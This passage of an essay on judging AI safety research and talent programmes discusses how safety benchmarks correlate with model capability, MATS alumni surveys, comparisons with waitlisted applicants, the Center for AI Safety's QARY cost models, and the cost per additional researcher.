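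A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's online summary, raised another objection. Newer models are more capable but have also had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. A company could also lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing which models to include. A co-author of the study agreed that the correlations don't show causes, and suggested calculating them only among models trained in similar ways. The 2024 models are long out of date, and the summary notes that TruthfulQA had seemed less correlated with capability when models were weaker.

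Later work also shows that these correlations can be unstable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models on R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions. On their first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed correlated at 0.85 with its general knowledge. On 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. When they scored the models on harmless and unsafe records together, it was 0.71. Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test therefore depends on the choice of models and scoring method.

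A method can also improve a safety score by making a model less capable. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, the one with the best AgentHarm score had the second-worst score on graduate-level science questions. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 24 of the 40 agent benchmarks measure only safety, so they would not show if a safer agent had become useless.

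A funder should therefore ask for capability results next to every safety result. Suppose Ruth finds a training method that raises an open model's score on an honesty test from 60 to 70, and its capability score from 50 to 55. She then tests ordinary models from the same family and finds that each extra point of capability goes with 1.2 points of honesty:

expected from capability alone: 5 × 1.2 = 6 points

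left over: 10 − 6 = 4 points

About four of the ten points are progress that a better ordinary model would not have brought. If such a model would have brought all ten, Ruth would have found a capabilities method, though perhaps a useful one.

This test covers only the model the evaluator is examining, not later uses of the research, such as ChatGPT's use of training on human feedback, so she should also check a few years later who used a result and what for. Some spillover is probably worth accepting, since research often turns out differently from the plan. In an online argument about Anthropic's fellowship programme, one defender was untroubled by the idea of a sixth of the projects ending up mainly about something else and another sixth being useful for both safety and capabilities. But a funder who accepts some spillover should say in advance what share would be too much.

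### People who would have joined anyway

The most detailed public evidence on what happens to newcomers comes from MATS. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, whether in a job, in an internship or independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities, though MATS notes that two more capabilities researchers replied too late to be counted.

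The people who didn't reply could change the picture a great deal. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they were doing alignment research:

if none of the other 85 were: 56 ÷ 157 ≈ 36%

if all of them were: 141 ÷ 157 ≈ 90%

The true share was probably well above 36%, since many of the people who didn't answer the survey were probably still in the field. The evaluator could narrow the range in a few days by looking up the 85 who didn't respond. Chris Clay did something similar for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships. About 80% of the alumni still seemed to work in AI safety, although Clay judged this by eye, without a formal definition.

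Even a perfect count of alumni would not show how many researchers the programme added to the field. MATS asked alumni about their publications, and 78% said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* criticises this figure for combining the two answers and having no comparison group. Someone who thinks there was only a 10% chance that their publication depended on the programme could answer "possibly". Participants also can't easily know what they would have done otherwise, and they have reason to be generous to a programme that helped them.

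According to the same critique, perhaps the most important answer is that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that keen might well have found another way into the field. But they were answering a question about money, and 72% of alumni named mentorship as a large part of what they gained. The 30% figure is weaker evidence that MATS had no effect on some people than that it could have paid them less.

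MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that the 123 respondents are probably more engaged and successful than average, so their answers are an upper bound on the programme's effect. It also lists 94% of one recent cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, so either the categories overlap or there is an error.

The answers about how MATS helped are more useful. Thirty-two respondents mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills can add to what the field achieves, but a stronger résumé or reference may only help one alignment researcher get a job that another would have taken, especially while jobs are scarcer than fellowships.

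#### A comparison with people who nearly got in

A better test is to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made roughly 120 offers and waitlisted another 63. In earlier rounds, application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. This makes choosing fellows difficult, but it helps an evaluator because applicants just above and just below the line are probably similar.

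With only 63 people in each group, the comparison would be imprecise. If 80% of accepted fellows and 60% of waitlisted applicants were working in alignment three years later, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Combining four similar cohorts would halve that margin.

Waitlisted applicants may also join other fellowships, which makes the difference look smaller. But rejection may itself discourage people. The organisers of a student fellowship at Yale suspected that people they rejected became less willing to get involved, according to *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive*. If so, comparing them with accepted applicants would overstate how much the fellowship helped.

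A lottery would make the comparison fairer. A programme could admit its 80 strongest applicants as usual, then draw the other 40 at random from 100 people whom its reviewers couldn't confidently rank. The evaluator would still have to account for rejected applicants being discouraged or joining other fellowships, but not for any difference in ability or motivation between the two groups. The programme would lose little, because applications predict performance poorly.

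### What the Center for AI Safety's models assume

A funder sometimes has to choose before anyone can follow participants for three years. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published cost-effectiveness models for this purpose. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The models multiply several factors for each year of a participant's career and add up the years:

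QARYs per year = research time × type of researcher × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI

A programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it. The models therefore include the counterfactual effect explicitly, but as an assumption, not a measurement.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
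| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One very able research scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One very able PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |

The social event's estimated cost-effectiveness, 170 times that of hiring a scientist, depends mostly on an assumed shift in what the attendees worked on afterwards. The models use a relevance scale on which robustness is 1 and research on hidden backdoors in AI models is 10, with an assumed rise of about 0.05 in the average attendee's score because of the event. The average would rise by the same amount if one attendee in 200 switched from an irrelevant subject to backdoors. About 300 people came, so estimating the event's benefit at 150 QARYs is equivalent to guessing that one or two of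 them made that switch. A reader who went through the code found the benefit, about half a QARY per attendee, surprisingly large.

The results also depend on the weights given to different researchers. A scientist counts as 10 PhD students and a professor as 100. If a student's year counted the same as a scientist's, the PhD would yield 87 QARYs, or about 350 per $1 million, which is more per dollar than hiring the scientist. Both estimates also assume that without the money the person would have done nothing relevant to safety, which is the most favourable assumption possible for a grant.

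The timing of research also has a large effect. In the models, research next year is 20% less valuable than research today, so a year of work now is worth about six years of work in eight years' time. Someone who thinks research will become 20% more valuable each year, because there will be better AI models to study, would value a year of work now at only 0.23 years of work in eight years' time. Switching from the first assumption to the second makes a programme for students look about 26 times better relative to one for working researchers.

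The modellers described most of their inputs as second-hand guesses made after a moment's thought. They suggested that future evaluations compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. Until someone makes that comparison, the models are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for ranking programmes.

### The cost of one additional researcher

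Take the year-long fellowships for established researchers in the donor's plans, which cost $5 million for 20 people. Three years later, 12 of the 20 work on alignment, and the evaluator estimates that 7 would have done so anyway:

cost per participant: $5,000,000 ÷ 20 = $250,000

cost per participant working on alignment: $5,000,000 ÷ 12 ≈ $417,000

cost per additional researcher: $5,000,000 ÷ (12 − 7) = $1,000,000

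A programme's annual report would probably feature one of the first two figures, but the donor needs the third. It is very sensitive to the 7:

| Would have worked on alignment anyway | Additional researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | $417,000 |
| 3 | 9 | $556,000 |
| 5 | 7 | $714,000 |
| 7 | 5 | $1,000,000 |
| 9 | 3 | $1,667,000 |
| 11 | 1 | $5,000,000 |
| 12 | 0 | No finite cost |

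If the evaluator got the 7 by following 20 similar applicants who just missed a place, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 11 because of chance alone. Each additional researcher would then cost between $556,000 and $5 million, a range too wide to guide a decision. With 200 such applicants, the figure would narrow to about 6 to 8 people, and the cost to between $833,000 and $1.25 million per additional researcher. Few programmes have that many such applicants in a year, so several would need to ask the same questions and share their data.

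The headcount also leaves out people who joined sooner because of the programme. If each of the 7 joined a year earlier, they added 7 researcher-years. If the 5 additional people worked on alignment for all three years, they added 15, for a total of 22 at about $227,000 per researcher-year. But if 2 of the 5 took jobs that other alignment researchers would have filled, only 3 people are additional, and each cost $1.67 million.

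A million dollars per researcher may not be too much. If the researcher stays for ten years, the donor pays $100,000 per year of work, and an employer pays the salary on top of that. A single unusual outcome can also matter more than the average. One MATS alumnus wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the programme.

### Measures to fix before spending

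The donor and the programme should agree on a few measures before the first payment, while neither knows which would make the programme look good:

- **Retention.** How many participants spend at least half their working time on alignment after three years? People whom nobody can trace count as having left.
- **Difference from near misses.** How many applicants who narrowly missed a place do the same? The programme has to ask all applicants for permission to contact them later.
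- **Results used by others.** How many results has a group with no shared authors or funding reproduced, built on or used in a model? Citations alone are too easy to collect.
- **New supervisors.** How many participants supervise someone else's alignment research after five years? This matters most while supervisors are scarcer than applicants.
- **Capability gains.** How much of each improvement in safety would a more capable model have brought anyway?

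They should also write down what result would end the funding. For the 20 fellowships, that might be fewer than three additional researchers after three years. The evaluator shouldn't work for the programme, and should publish the answer even if it is embarrassing. Two percent of the $5 million, or $100,000, would pay someone for several months to trace the participants and the applicants who narrowly missed out, read the papers and ask other groups what they used.
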